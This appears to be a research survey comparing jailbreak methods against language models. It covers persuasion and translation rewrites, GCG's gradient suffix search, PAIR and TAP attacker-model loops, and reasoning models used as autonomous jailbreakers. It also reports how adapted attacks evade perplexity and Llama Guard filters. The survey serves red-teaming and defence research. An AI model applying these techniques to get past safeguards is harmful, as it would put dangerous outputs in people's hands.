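The clearest recent comparison uses *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which applies 20 prepared rewrites to the same set of harmful requests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports results for a Qwen3.5 model on 403 of these requests. The model complied with roughly 16% of them without any rewriting, so some of the rates below include requests that needed no jailbreak.

| Rewrite | Requests the model complied with |
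|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 59.3% |
| Misrepresentation | 49.4% |
| Evidence-based persuasion | 45.2% |
| Translation into Tamil | 34.7% |
| Translation into Malayalam | 29.5% |
| Slang | 21.8% |
| Caesar cipher (each letter shifted along the alphabet) | 4.7% |
| Atbash cipher (the alphabet reversed) | 0.5% |

Persuasion still works on this model, and so does translation into some languages, though French and Chinese had little effect. Role-play made the model less likely to comply than a plain request did. The role-play rewrites were less elaborate than the persona prompts that Wei and colleagues tested, so other personas may still work.

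The low cipher figures may understate what an attacker could achieve. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), SORRY-Bench decodes every answer to a cipher prompt, even if the model replied in ordinary English. Decoding turns such a reply into nonsense, which the judge counts as a failed attack. The text ciphers that Azulay and colleagues tested still worked on most requests with some recent models.

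The Qwen model also became harder to persuade when *PsychoSafe* added instructions for handling such requests, although logical appeals still worked 46.2% of the time. After further training, which helped far more, Qwen3.5-27B appeared to comply in only 9 of 22,971 tests with rewritten requests, and a manual check found no real jailbreak among them.

The newest evidence on past-tense jailbreaks comes from OpenAI's (2025) tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with some external safeguards relaxed. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that past-tense requests were a particular weakness. The main measure covered only the most harmful tenth of attempts, so it can't be compared with the 2024 success rates. In one set of tests, the Claude models matched o3 once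 OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

Newer models generally refuse plain harmful requests more reliably, according to Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), but this doesn't make them equally resistant to jailbreaks. Their survey lists 116 distinct attacks. Developers can train against a known type of rewriting, as Anthropic apparently did with role-play, but that training may not cover the next type. Researchers also can't easily tell exactly when a weakness disappeared. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often change their models without announcing it, which makes earlier results hard to reproduce.

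### How useful the answers are

A rewritten prompt can avoid a refusal and still fail to get what the attacker wanted. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated an example from Yong and colleagues in which GPT-4 appeared to give bomb-making instructions in Scots Gaelic. The published answer had been cut short. In three new runs, the full answers began in much the same way but continued with vague advice about planning and testing, and contained nothing usable about explosives. Souly and colleagues describe the results of their attempts to reproduce the example as generally vacuous or incoherent. The original labels required only that GPT-4 engage with a request, so the 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic is better read as the share of requests it engaged with.

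Their own test, StrongREJECT, contains 313 requests and asks a language model to grade each answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that is completely vague and unconvincing therefore scores zero, the same as a refusal.

Souly and colleagues checked the StrongREJECT grader against human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored answers 0.01 too high on average. A common shortcut, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, scored them 0.48 too high. Much of a high reported success rate can therefore come from a lenient grader.

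The researchers then used StrongREJECT to grade 37 jailbreaks, and only two averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o. Persuasion was among the most effective methods, so its success does not depend on a lenient judge. Taking the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request raised the average to 0.95, so an attacker who can try many of them and recognise a good answer will nearly always get one.

Rewriting a request can lower a jailbreak's score by making the answer worse, even when the model doesn't refuse. To separate this effect from refusals, Souly and colleagues applied the same jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. The rewrites that most often got past refusals on other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on 171 harmless exam questions.

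Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this cost with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse maths or biology questions, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were correct. If A is the original model's accuracy and B is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers, then

jailbreak tax = (A − B) / A

A tax of zero means the attacker gets answers as good as the original model's. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 44.5% of the hardest competition maths problems in the test. An attack that translated the questions had a tax of more than 40%, which left accuracy below 27%. PAIR, which uses an attacker model to revise prompts in response to replies, had a tax of more than 80% on the same problems, and its tax reached 91% on school maths.

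Other jailbreaks largely preserved accuracy, including filling the prompt with examples of answered questions and overriding the instruction to refuse with a new one. The loss of accuracy had no clear relation to how often an attack got past refusals, so success rate alone doesn't measure how useful an attack is. The loss was no smaller in larger models.

Artificial refusals might behave differently from real safety training, so Nikolić and colleagues also reworded maths problems to mention subjects such as weapons and drugs, which Claude 3.5 Haiku normally refused to discuss. PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26%. Maths is a demanding test, since one misread number makes the answer wrong. Rewording would probably do less damage to a request for a misleading news article than to a request for exact technical instructions.

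## Attacker models that rewrite prompts against gradient-optimised suffixes

An attacker who reads the model's replies can revise each attempt instead of sending prepared rewordings. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to revise the prompts, and these models often find a jailbreak within a few dozen queries. GCG, the standard gradient attack on text, runs the target model about 256,000 times to produce one suffix. Even so, in the largest comparison, GCG succeeded more often on most of the open models. It does much worse when the attacker lacks the target's weights, and results from 2026 are mixed even when the attacker has them.

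### How GCG shortlists and tests tokens

Earlier text optimisers had mostly failed against safety-trained models. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), introduced by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, did far better. It is a suffix attack, and the suffix usually has 20 tokens. The loss it tries to lower is

L(x) = −log p(t | x)

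where x is the whole prompt and t is an opening for the answer that agrees to the request and repeats it. The lower the loss, the more likely the model is to begin its answer that way.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to swap a single token in the suffix. Testing them all at every step would take too long. A single gradient calculation gives a rough prediction for each one, and GCG keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, or 5,120 swaps in total. It then picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each resulting prompt and adopts the swap with the lowest measured loss. With the new suffix in place, it computes a fresh gradient and repeats the process. The standard attack takes 500 steps, so the total is

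500 steps × 512 candidates = 256,000 evaluations.

The attack computes only 500 gradients, so nearly all of the work goes into checking candidates chosen using them. On images, PGD can follow the gradient without this checking.

Zou and colleagues also found that the gradient was of little use without a good way to choose and test candidate swaps. In one test, the attacker had to make Llama-2 7B output an exact harmful sentence or phrase. GCG succeeded on 57 of 100 targets. PEZ and GBDA, which use gradients to adjust continuous stand-ins for the tokens, succeeded on none. AutoPrompt used the same kind of gradient shortlist as GCG and the same number of evaluations, but at each step it tested swaps at only one position, chosen in advance, and it succeeded on 3 targets.

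### Why the gradient misleads

A small example shows how badly the gradient can misjudge the replacement of a whole token. Suppose that along the straight line from token a's embedding to token b's the loss is

L(s) = 3 − 2s + 4s²

where s is 0 at a and 1 at b. The slope at a is −2, so the gradient predicts that the swap will lower the loss from 3 to 1. In fact the loss at b is 5. An image attacker facing the same curve could stop a quarter of the way along, where the loss is 2.75. A text attacker can't, because there is no token there.

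Swapping a token also changes how the model processes the tokens around it, so two swaps that each lower the loss on their own may raise it when combined. This is a reason to change one token at a time and recompute the gradient after each change.

Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, give a similar explanation for GCG's failures on heavily defended models. They also found that GCG succeeded on 25% of requests against Llama-3 8B at its usual precision, but on none when they compressed the model to four bits per weight. They suggest that compression makes the gradient's predictions less accurate.

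### PAIR and TAP

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR, which searches for jailbreak prompts using an attacker model instead of gradients. The attacker model is given a harmful goal and instructions that describe one general approach, such as role-play or an appeal to logic. It writes a prompt, and the target replies without seeing any earlier attempts. A judge then scores the reply. If the attempt failed, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and score, notes what to improve, and writes a new version.

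The standard attack runs 30 of these conversations for up to three rounds each, so it makes at most 90 queries per request. It jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of 100 requests, GPT-4 on 48% and GPT-3.5 on 51%. Successful attacks took an average of 10 queries on Vicuna, 24 on GPT-4 and 33 on GPT-3.5. The attack did poorly against models with more extensive safety training, succeeding on 4% of requests for Llama-2 7B and none for Claude 2.1.

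Revision seems to matter less than this design suggests. Chao and colleagues found that a conversation was most likely to succeed in its first or second round. Further rounds helped less and less, and after 50 the attacker model tended to get stuck repeating itself, so they chose many short conversations over a few long ones. PAIR mostly draws many different candidates from a good source, then revises each once or twice.

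*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR into a branching search called TAP. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every prompt kept from the previous round. An evaluator model discards any that no longer ask for the same thing, which saves queries. The rest go to the target, the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10, and the ten best prompts go into the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which still uses TAP as its starting point, describes TAP as beam search, meaning that it carries forward a fixed number of the best candidates.

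On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% of 50 requests with an average of 16 queries, compared with 78% and 40 queries for PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues then removed parts of the attack and tested it on GPT-4 Turbo.

| Version of TAP | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without discarding off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching, repeated up to 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |

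Branching made the largest difference. Discarding off-topic prompts also raised the success rate, probably because they could otherwise take some of the ten places from better prompts.

These success rates may be too high, because GPT-4 both guided TAP's search and judged whether the final answer was a success. A search that keeps whatever GPT-4 scores highly will also find attempts that it scores highly by mistake. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, criticise both PAIR and TAP for this and use a separate classifier for the final score.

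### What a language model adds as a source of candidates

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. If a language model treats about ten tokens as plausible at each position, it narrows these to 10²⁰, or one in 10⁷⁰, before anyone queries the target. This helps only if jailbreaks are more common among the remaining strings. On Vicuna they must have been common, since an average of ten queries per success corresponds very roughly to one working prompt in ten.

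The gradient gives detailed information, but only about how tiny changes to one prompt affect the chance that one model starts its reply with a particular opening. It can't be used to find a change as large as turning the request into a scene from a play. An attacker model can propose such a change because it has learned what kinds of text contain the information the attacker wants. It can also use the wording of a refusal, which may show what triggered it.

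Chao and colleagues' tests suggest that much of the useful knowledge in PAIR came from people who already knew what tended to work. Removing the example attacks from the attacker model's instructions lowered PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 76%, while removing the instruction to assess each attempt lowered it only to 87%. When the researchers tried each general approach separately, role-play alone produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks that PAIR had found on Vicuna.

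A language model is much less effective at writing jailbreaks without this help. In one HarmBench attack, an attacker model writes prompts with no feedback from the target. Averaged over 29 models, about a quarter of these prompts succeeded, roughly the same share as for plain requests. PAIR reached 41% on the same models. PAIR's attacker also had more detailed instructions and could make several attempts at each request, so the difference isn't due to feedback alone.

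Prompts from attacker models also tend to work better on models they weren't written for. Of the PAIR prompts that had succeeded on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's suffixes. But on GPT-3.5, GCG did slightly better, with 57% against PAIR's 52%. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had reported much better transfer from GCG to GPT-4, with at least one of several suffixes working on 47% of requests. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that companies may since have updated their models to resist such suffixes.

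Zou and colleagues report a small, informal test in which one of them took the requests on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each. Nearly all the reworded requests worked. The test used a 2023 model, but it suggests that the gradient attack often failed because it left the request unchanged.

### GCG, PAIR and TAP on the same models

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench because earlier papers had used different requests, judges and answer lengths. They found that answer length alone could change a measured success rate by up to 30%. The table shows six of the open models they tested. The judge counted any clear attempt to carry out the request as a success, even if the content was wrong.

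| Target | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.8% | 32.5% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.8% | 37.5% | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 19.8% | 67.0% | 47.5% | 54.8% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 46.0% | 66.3% | 52.5% | 63.5% |
| Starling 7B | 57.0% | 66.0% | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| R2D2 | 14.2% | 5.5% | 48.0% | 60.8% |

All three attacks ran on 19 open models. GCG averaged 54.3%, TAP 51.2% and PAIR 45.7%, and GCG beat TAP on 14 of the 19. Its lead was largest on the Llama 2 models, which almost always refused plain requests. Several of the other models often complied without any jailbreak, so results on them are weaker evidence of how well an attack overcomes safety training.

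GCG's worst result was on R2D2, a model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against a constantly updated pool of GCG suffixes. GCG could no longer reach a low loss, and its suffixes worked less often than plain requests. The training protected much less against PAIR and TAP. The result shows a weakness in GCG rather than a disadvantage of having the weights. Attacks designed around a particular defence may do better than standard GCG.

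GCG could attack commercial models only with suffixes optimised on open ones. These suffixes succeeded on 22.3% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 33.0% for PAIR and 36.4% for TAP.

The comparison may understate what PAIR and TAP can do. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, where the original attacks had used stronger commercial models such as GPT-4. They also tested a set of TAP prompts that had been written against GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge. These prompts worked on 58.5% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, a much higher rate than attacking GPT-4 Turbo directly with Mixtral as the judge. A judge that recognises good answers more reliably seems to make the attack much more successful.

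The methods also search different parts of the input space. GCG varies only a 20-token suffix, which can be gibberish, while PAIR and TAP can rewrite the whole prompt but in practice produce ordinary language. When one attack beats another, the cause could be the search method or the part of the space it searches.

Success rates for the same attack on the same model can vary widely between papers. GCG's success rate on Llama-2 7B was 56% when Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix for each request, 32.5% in HarmBench, and 2% in Chao and colleagues' tests. The requests and judges differed, and probably other settings too. A ranking from one paper is therefore weak evidence unless the gap is large or other researchers find the same ranking.

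### What a query costs

Chao and colleagues count 256,000 queries for GCG and an average of 10 for each PAIR success on Vicuna, a ratio of more than 25,000 to one. But they report running times of 1.8 hours for GCG and 34 seconds for PAIR, a ratio of only about 190 to one. The ratios differ so much because a "query" means something different in each attack.

In GCG, each evaluation takes one pass through the network to compute the probability of a fixed opening to the reply. In PAIR, the target answers each query with up to 150 tokens, and each token requires its own pass. The attacker model must also write the prompt, and the judge must read the reply. TAP adds a check for off-topic prompts. A gradient step requires a backward pass and enough memory to hold the whole model and its intermediate results.

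The running times aren't directly comparable either. PAIR took 34 seconds using paid services that ran the models on remote hardware, for about three cents. GCG took 1.8 hours on the attacker's own graphics processor. Mazeika and colleagues needed only about 20 minutes per suffix on the same type of processor, but they used their own implementation and a smaller target.

GCG can also reuse the result of one optimisation across many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix for 25 requests to Llama-2 7B, and it worked on 84% of 100 new ones. PAIR starts again for each request. But a company can see, limit and charge for PAIR's queries to its service, while it can't see what GCG does on the attacker's own copy of a model. Which attack takes fewer resources therefore depends on what the attacker already has and how many requests they want answered. The published tables don't establish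 that either method is more efficient overall.

### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR's original attacker models were weak by later standards. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) used four reasoning models as attackers, which work through a problem in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Each received one set of instructions, then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models. Unlike in PAIR, the targets saw the whole conversation, so an attacker could begin harmlessly and build up to the harmful request.

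The researchers used 70 harmful requests and counted a success only when the answer received the highest harm score, reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. Their overall success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. If each pairing had an independent 9% chance of success, the overall rate would still be about 97%. The separate results for each model are more informative, although they also appear to combine several pairings.

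| Attacker model | Requests that succeeded on at least one of nine targets |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% |

The target models differed just as much. At least one attacker succeeded on 90% of requests to DeepSeek-V3, 61% to GPT-4o and 34% to o4-mini, but only 3% to Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers sent the requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave an answer with the highest harm score only about 4% of the time, so the conversations made a large difference.

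Hagendorff and colleagues warn that each new generation of models could be used to break the safeguards of earlier ones. Their results fit with *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, which found that success rose with the attacker's general ability. But they provide only limited support for that trend, because every attacker in Hagendorff's study had a reasoning scratchpad. Qwen3 235B failed largely because it revealed its strategy to the target or became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds once it had succeeded.

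An attacker model must therefore comply with requests to write attacks as well as be capable of writing them. Chao and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023, when GPT-3.5 did worse as an attacker than two open models. They suggested that this was because of its safety training and its difficulty keeping to the required format.

The reasoning models also invented few new tactics. They used flattery and rapport-building in 85% of their messages, and often presented requests as educational or hypothetical. Most of these tactics were already in their instructions. Better attackers seem to gain mainly from applying familiar methods persistently and adapting them to the conversation. Targets are improving too, and the 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet shows that strong attackers don't necessarily succeed.

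### Gradient attacks and attacker models in 2026

Turbal and colleagues compared GCG, PAIR and TAP on four open models compressed to four bits per weight, with a limit of one hour per attack. They used 48 requests and HarmBench's judge. The last column shows their own attack, GCD (greedy coordinate diffusion).

| Target | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | TAP | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 4.2% | 0% | 4.2% | 6.3% | 85.4% |
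| Llama-3 70B | 4.2% | 4.2% | 20.8% | 16.7% | 70.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 4.2% | 68.8% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 97.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.1% | 77.1% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 100% |

GCG still had a clear lead over PAIR and TAP on two of the models, but its lead on Qwen-2.5 disappeared when a StrongREJECT grader scored the quality of the answers. GCG scored 0.49 out of 1, PAIR 0.52 and TAP 0.51. On Llama-3 8B, GCG's 0% reflects the compression, since it reached 25% on the uncompressed model.

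Like GCG, GCD tests many single-token swaps and keeps the best, using much the same loss. But it gets its candidate tokens from a diffusion language model instead of a gradient. This model is trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, and it proposes tokens that fit the surrounding sentence. GCD needs the target's output probabilities but not its weights.

This is close to a direct comparison of the two sources of candidates, and the language model's suggestions did much better. However, GCD also writes an 80-token prompt where standard GCG adds a 20-token suffix, and it uses additional models to choose among its successful prompts. The experiment shows that a search over tokens can succeed without gradients, but not how much of the improvement came from the new shortlist.

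Other hybrids do use gradients to write readable text. COLD-Attack, from 2024, adjusts continuous scores for the tokens, using a loss that rewards fluent text as well as the desired opening. It then converts the scores into words. Turbal and colleagues point out that this conversion loses some of the precision gained during optimisation. AutoDAN instead produces readable prompts by evolving jailbreaks written by people, using the target's output probabilities to choose the best. In Turbal and colleagues' tests, AutoDAN succeeded on more than 90% of requests to Qwen-2.5 and Mistral but on none to either Llama-3 model.

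Gradient attacks have also improved. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *NonTextual Target Attack* that GCG is limited by optimising for a fixed opening to the answer. Llama-3 usually starts its answers with a different word from GCG's standard target, and GCG succeeded on only 39% of requests to it after 100 steps. Their attack doesn't require any particular wording. It uses a safety classifier's gradients to work out how the current answer would have to change to be rated unsafe, then uses the target model's gradients to adjust the suffix to move the answer in that direction. It averaged 96.8% success after 100 steps on five open models, more than 40 percentage points ahead of earlier gradient attacks.

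Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of black-box attacks to their lack of gradients. That may be true of the open models they tested, which had about seven or eight billion parameters. But GCD's results show that a black-box attacker who can see output probabilities may not need gradients to do well. Even among attacks with gradients, a better loss function made a large difference, much as it had for PGD on image classifiers.

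In *LASH*, Nafi, Suya and colleagues (2026) compared four attacks available to attackers who see only text, testing them on six models. They limited the attacks that search through repeated queries to 160 queries per request. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies as it runs, while FlipAttack applies a prepared transformation to the text. Their own attack, LASH, briefly runs PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, has a language model blend the resulting prompts, and adjusts the weight of each according to the target's replies.

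| Target | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | FlipAttack | LASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1% | 31% | 7% | 8% | 80% |
| Llama-3 8B | 18% | 68% | 50% | 51% | 89% |
| Vicuna 7B | 49% | 17% | 38% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 51% | 40% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 53% | 62% | 53% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1% | 24% | 12% | 10% | 31% |

Each of the four older attacks beat the other three on at least one model. LASH averaged 74.5% with about 30 queries, so different kinds of rewording seem to complement each other. But GPT-4o mini both guided LASH's search and judged its final answers, a problem Mazeika and colleagues had criticised in PAIR and TAP. TAP's 68% on Llama-3 8B is also more than ten times the rate Turbal and colleagues measured. GPT-5.4 nano, the newest of the six models, was the hardest to break, and even LASH succeeded on fewer than a third of requests.

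## Jailbreaks restricted to text that reads like ordinary language

Researchers can also test the effect of freedom by restricting jailbreakers. Boreiko and colleagues did this with a rule that rejects prompts containing very unusual sequences of words. Attacks that search over tokens succeeded somewhat less often under the rule, but still more often than PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the request in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate hardly changed. However, the rule is much looser than a perturbation ball. Older attacks on text classifiers faced a stricter constraint because they had to preserve the meaning of a particular text, and gradients gave a modest advantage in those attacks.

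### Scoring text by its word pairs

The rule uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. Boreiko and colleagues chose a very simple kind of language model, an N-gram model, which only counts how often sequences of N tokens occur in a large collection of text. They set N to 2, so their model counts pairs. It estimates the probability that token b comes after token a as

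P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

The perplexity of a string of W tokens is then

PPL = [ 1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w_W | w_W₋₁) ]^(1/(W−1))

Suppose that "the" occurs 1,000 times in a small collection of text and "cat" follows it 50 times. "Cat" occurs 100 times, with "sat" after it 10 times, and "sat" occurs 80 times, with "down" after it 20 times. The pairs in "the cat sat down" then have probabilities of 1/20, 1/10 and 1/4, so the phrase's perplexity is the cube root of 20 × 10 × 4, or about 9.3. This means the model predicts each word about as well as someone guessing among nine equally likely words. If the same words appear in the order "cat the down sat", each of these pairs occurs once in the collection, and "down" occurs 50 times, the perplexity is the cube root of 100 × 1,000 × 50, or about 171. The real model adds one to the count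 of every pair so that pairs missing from the collection don't have zero probability.

Boreiko and colleagues built their pair counts from about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, Reddit posts and other text. They score each prompt in sliding windows of eight tokens and reject it if any window reaches a perplexity of 38,276. This threshold is very lenient and lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. A model that gave equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give every string a perplexity of 32,000, so the rule rejects only windows that are less likely under the pair counts than under uniform random guessing.

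The rule measures how common the pairs are in mostly English text, not what they mean. It rejected one of 300 harmful requests in English, but 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish. It would therefore block some jailbreaks that rely on translation, though it rejected none of the requests in Chinese or Korean.

### Five attacks adapted to the rule

The experiment tested five attacks, GCG, PAIR, PRS, AutoDAN and BEAST, on ten open models released before 2025, and used HarmBench's judge. Every model received standing instructions to behave safely. PRS comes from some of the researchers behind Square Attack and works similarly. It places the request inside a human-written template, adds a 25-token suffix, changes tokens at random and keeps the changes that make a chosen opening to the answer more likely. It needs the target's output probabilities but no gradients. AutoDAN evolves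 jailbreaks written by people, and BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time from the target's own predictions.

An attack designed without the rule in mind might fail only because it tries prompts the rule forbids. The researchers therefore changed each attack to search among permitted prompts. GCG shortlisted only tokens that kept the prompt below the threshold. PRS drew its tokens from the 100,000 most common pairs and accepted a change only if it improved the loss and passed the rule. In PAIR, the attacker model wrote another version whenever a prompt failed the rule.

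| Attack | No rule | Original attack under the rule | Adapted attack under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

These are average success rates across the ten models. The rule stopped the original GCG and PRS attacks almost completely, but both recovered most of their success after adaptation, so testing only the original attacks would have overstated the rule's protection. The adapted PRS suffixes for Llama-2 7B had a median perplexity of about 36,000, just under the threshold, down from 12 million for the original ones. They still make little sense as a whole, because a string of fairly common pairs can satisfy the rule without forming a sentence.

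When the researchers lowered the threshold so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, the filter stopped more attacks, and PRS could hardly succeed on more than a quarter of requests to Llama-2 7B. A provider using this threshold would also reject many legitimate prompts.

The researchers compared the attacks by estimating how much computation each used, including any by attacker models and judges. For each model parameter, they counted two arithmetic operations per token in a forward pass and four per token in a backward pass. This allows GCG's evaluations to be compared with PAIR's conversations, which query counts do not. PRS had the highest success rate for the computation it used, but the estimate leaves out the work of preparing its template. The attacks also had unequal budgets, since each stopped by its own rule.

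On 50 requests to Llama-2 7B, the rule lowered PRS's success rate from 90% to 62% and raised its median computation by about half. When the researchers instead used a filter based on Llama-2's own perplexity, PRS again reached 62% but needed about 4.5 times as much computation as under the pair rule. They warn that such a filter can make a model look safer than it is, because researchers with limited computing power may give up before the attack succeeds.

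### Token search against rewriting

The table shows success rates on seven of the ten models, first with no rule and then for the adapted attack under the rule.

| Target | PRS | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 82% → 63% | 36% → 24% | 4% → 2% |
| Llama-2 13B | 96% → 91% | 28% → 19% | 2% → 2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 95% → 80% | 9% → 8% | 2% → 3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 97% → 96% | 10% → 7% | 4% → 3% |
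| Gemma 7B | 46% → 45% | 14% → 14% | 9% → 8% |
| Starling 7B | 96% → 96% | 61% → 56% | 51% → 51% |
| Vicuna 13B | 98% → 95% | 70% → 60% | 19% → 17% |

When jailbreaks had to read like ordinary language, GCG lost a few points and PAIR lost almost nothing, though GCG still beat PAIR on nine of the ten models. This result runs against the view that semantic search depends on the attacker's freedom and that gradients do best under tight limits. If that view were right, the rule would have hurt PAIR more than GCG.

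It doesn't refute the view, though, because the rule removes a kind of freedom that PAIR never used. The rule blocks gibberish, but role-play, false purposes and appeals to authority pass easily. PAIR also did unusually badly here. With no rule, it succeeded 19% of the time on Vicuna 13B, compared with 47.5% in HarmBench, while GCG's success rate on that model was about the same in both. The added safety instructions may have hurt PAIR more than GCG.

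PRS, the strongest attack, uses no gradients and succeeded more than three times as often as GCG, so these results don't favor gradients either. PRS combines a template of meaningful text that people wrote with a random search over tokens.

### Fluent text and harmless-looking text

The perplexity rule sets the same limits for every request and, unlike a perturbation ball, doesn't compare the attacker's input with an original. The attacker may therefore replace the request with any fluent text. The closest equivalent for images would be a rule that every picture must look like a photograph, which would let an attacker who started with a cat submit a dog.

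In 2026, Turbal and colleagues tested a stricter fluency filter and a second filter, Llama Guard, which is a language model trained to recognise harmful requests. The fluency filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity under the target model is higher than that of 90% of real user prompts. The table shows jailbreak success rates on Qwen-2.5 7B.

| Attack | No filter | Fluency filter | Llama Guard |
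|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.8% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 25.0% | 25.0% | 2.1% |
| TAP | 33.3% | 33.3% | 4.2% |
| AutoDAN | 91.7% | 91.7% | 0% |
| GCD | 97.9% | 97.9% | 85.4% |

The fluency filter again had no effect on the rewriting attacks, while the filter on meaning stopped most of them. This fits the idea that semantic search depends on being free to vary a prompt's meaning, which a perplexity rule doesn't restrict. The meaning filter was less effective on Llama-3 70B, where Llama Guard cut PAIR's successes from ten requests to five but TAP's only from eight to seven.

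GCG's scores of zero are weak evidence about the value of gradients, because Turbal and colleagues did not adapt GCG to either filter. By contrast, their own gradient-free attack, GCD, searched for prompts that would pass.

### Attacks that must preserve a sentence's meaning

Before jailbreaks, most research on text attacks concerned classifiers, such as programs that label a film review positive or negative. These attacks had a limit much more like the ball. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, required an altered text X′ to satisfy

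F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

where F is the classifier, X the original text and Sim an automatic score for similarity of meaning. A replacement text on another subject would fail the second condition, however fluent it was.

TextFooler uses only the classifier's scores. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones matter most, then tries up to 50 synonyms for each, starting with the most important. A synonym must be the same part of speech and keep the sentence similar enough to the original. On short film reviews, TextFooler lowered the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model of the time, from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed about a sixth of the words and used 166 queries on average. Removing the similarity check made the search easier, lowering accuracy to 6.2% with only 131 queries.

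*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) compares GBDA, the gradient attack that later failed against Vicuna, with TextFooler and two similar query attacks. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each attack.

| Attack | News topics | Yelp reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 97.3% | 93.0% |
| TextFooler | 12.6% | 6.6% | 13.6% |
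| BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 5.1% | 11.4% |
| BAE | 13.0% | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| GBDA with BERT's gradients | 2.5% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| GBDA with another model's gradients | 8.8% | 2.6% | 8.5% |

GBDA, using BERT's own gradients, beat all three query attacks on every dataset. On news, its texts also stayed closer to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.82 compared with 0.57 for TextFooler. But the two attacks worked under different limits, because GBDA only penalises changes in meaning and fluency, whereas TextFooler rejects any change that brings similarity below a fixed threshold.

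*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a later gradient attack, had a similar lead. It reported 93.5% success on short film reviews, compared with 82.8% to 86.6% for four query attacks and 85.7% for GBDA. TextGrad takes its candidate words from a language model and uses gradients to choose which words to replace and with what. On a classifier trained to resist TextFooler, its lead over the best query attack shrank to about four points. Hou and colleagues describe query attacks as the mainstream method for text, unlike for images.

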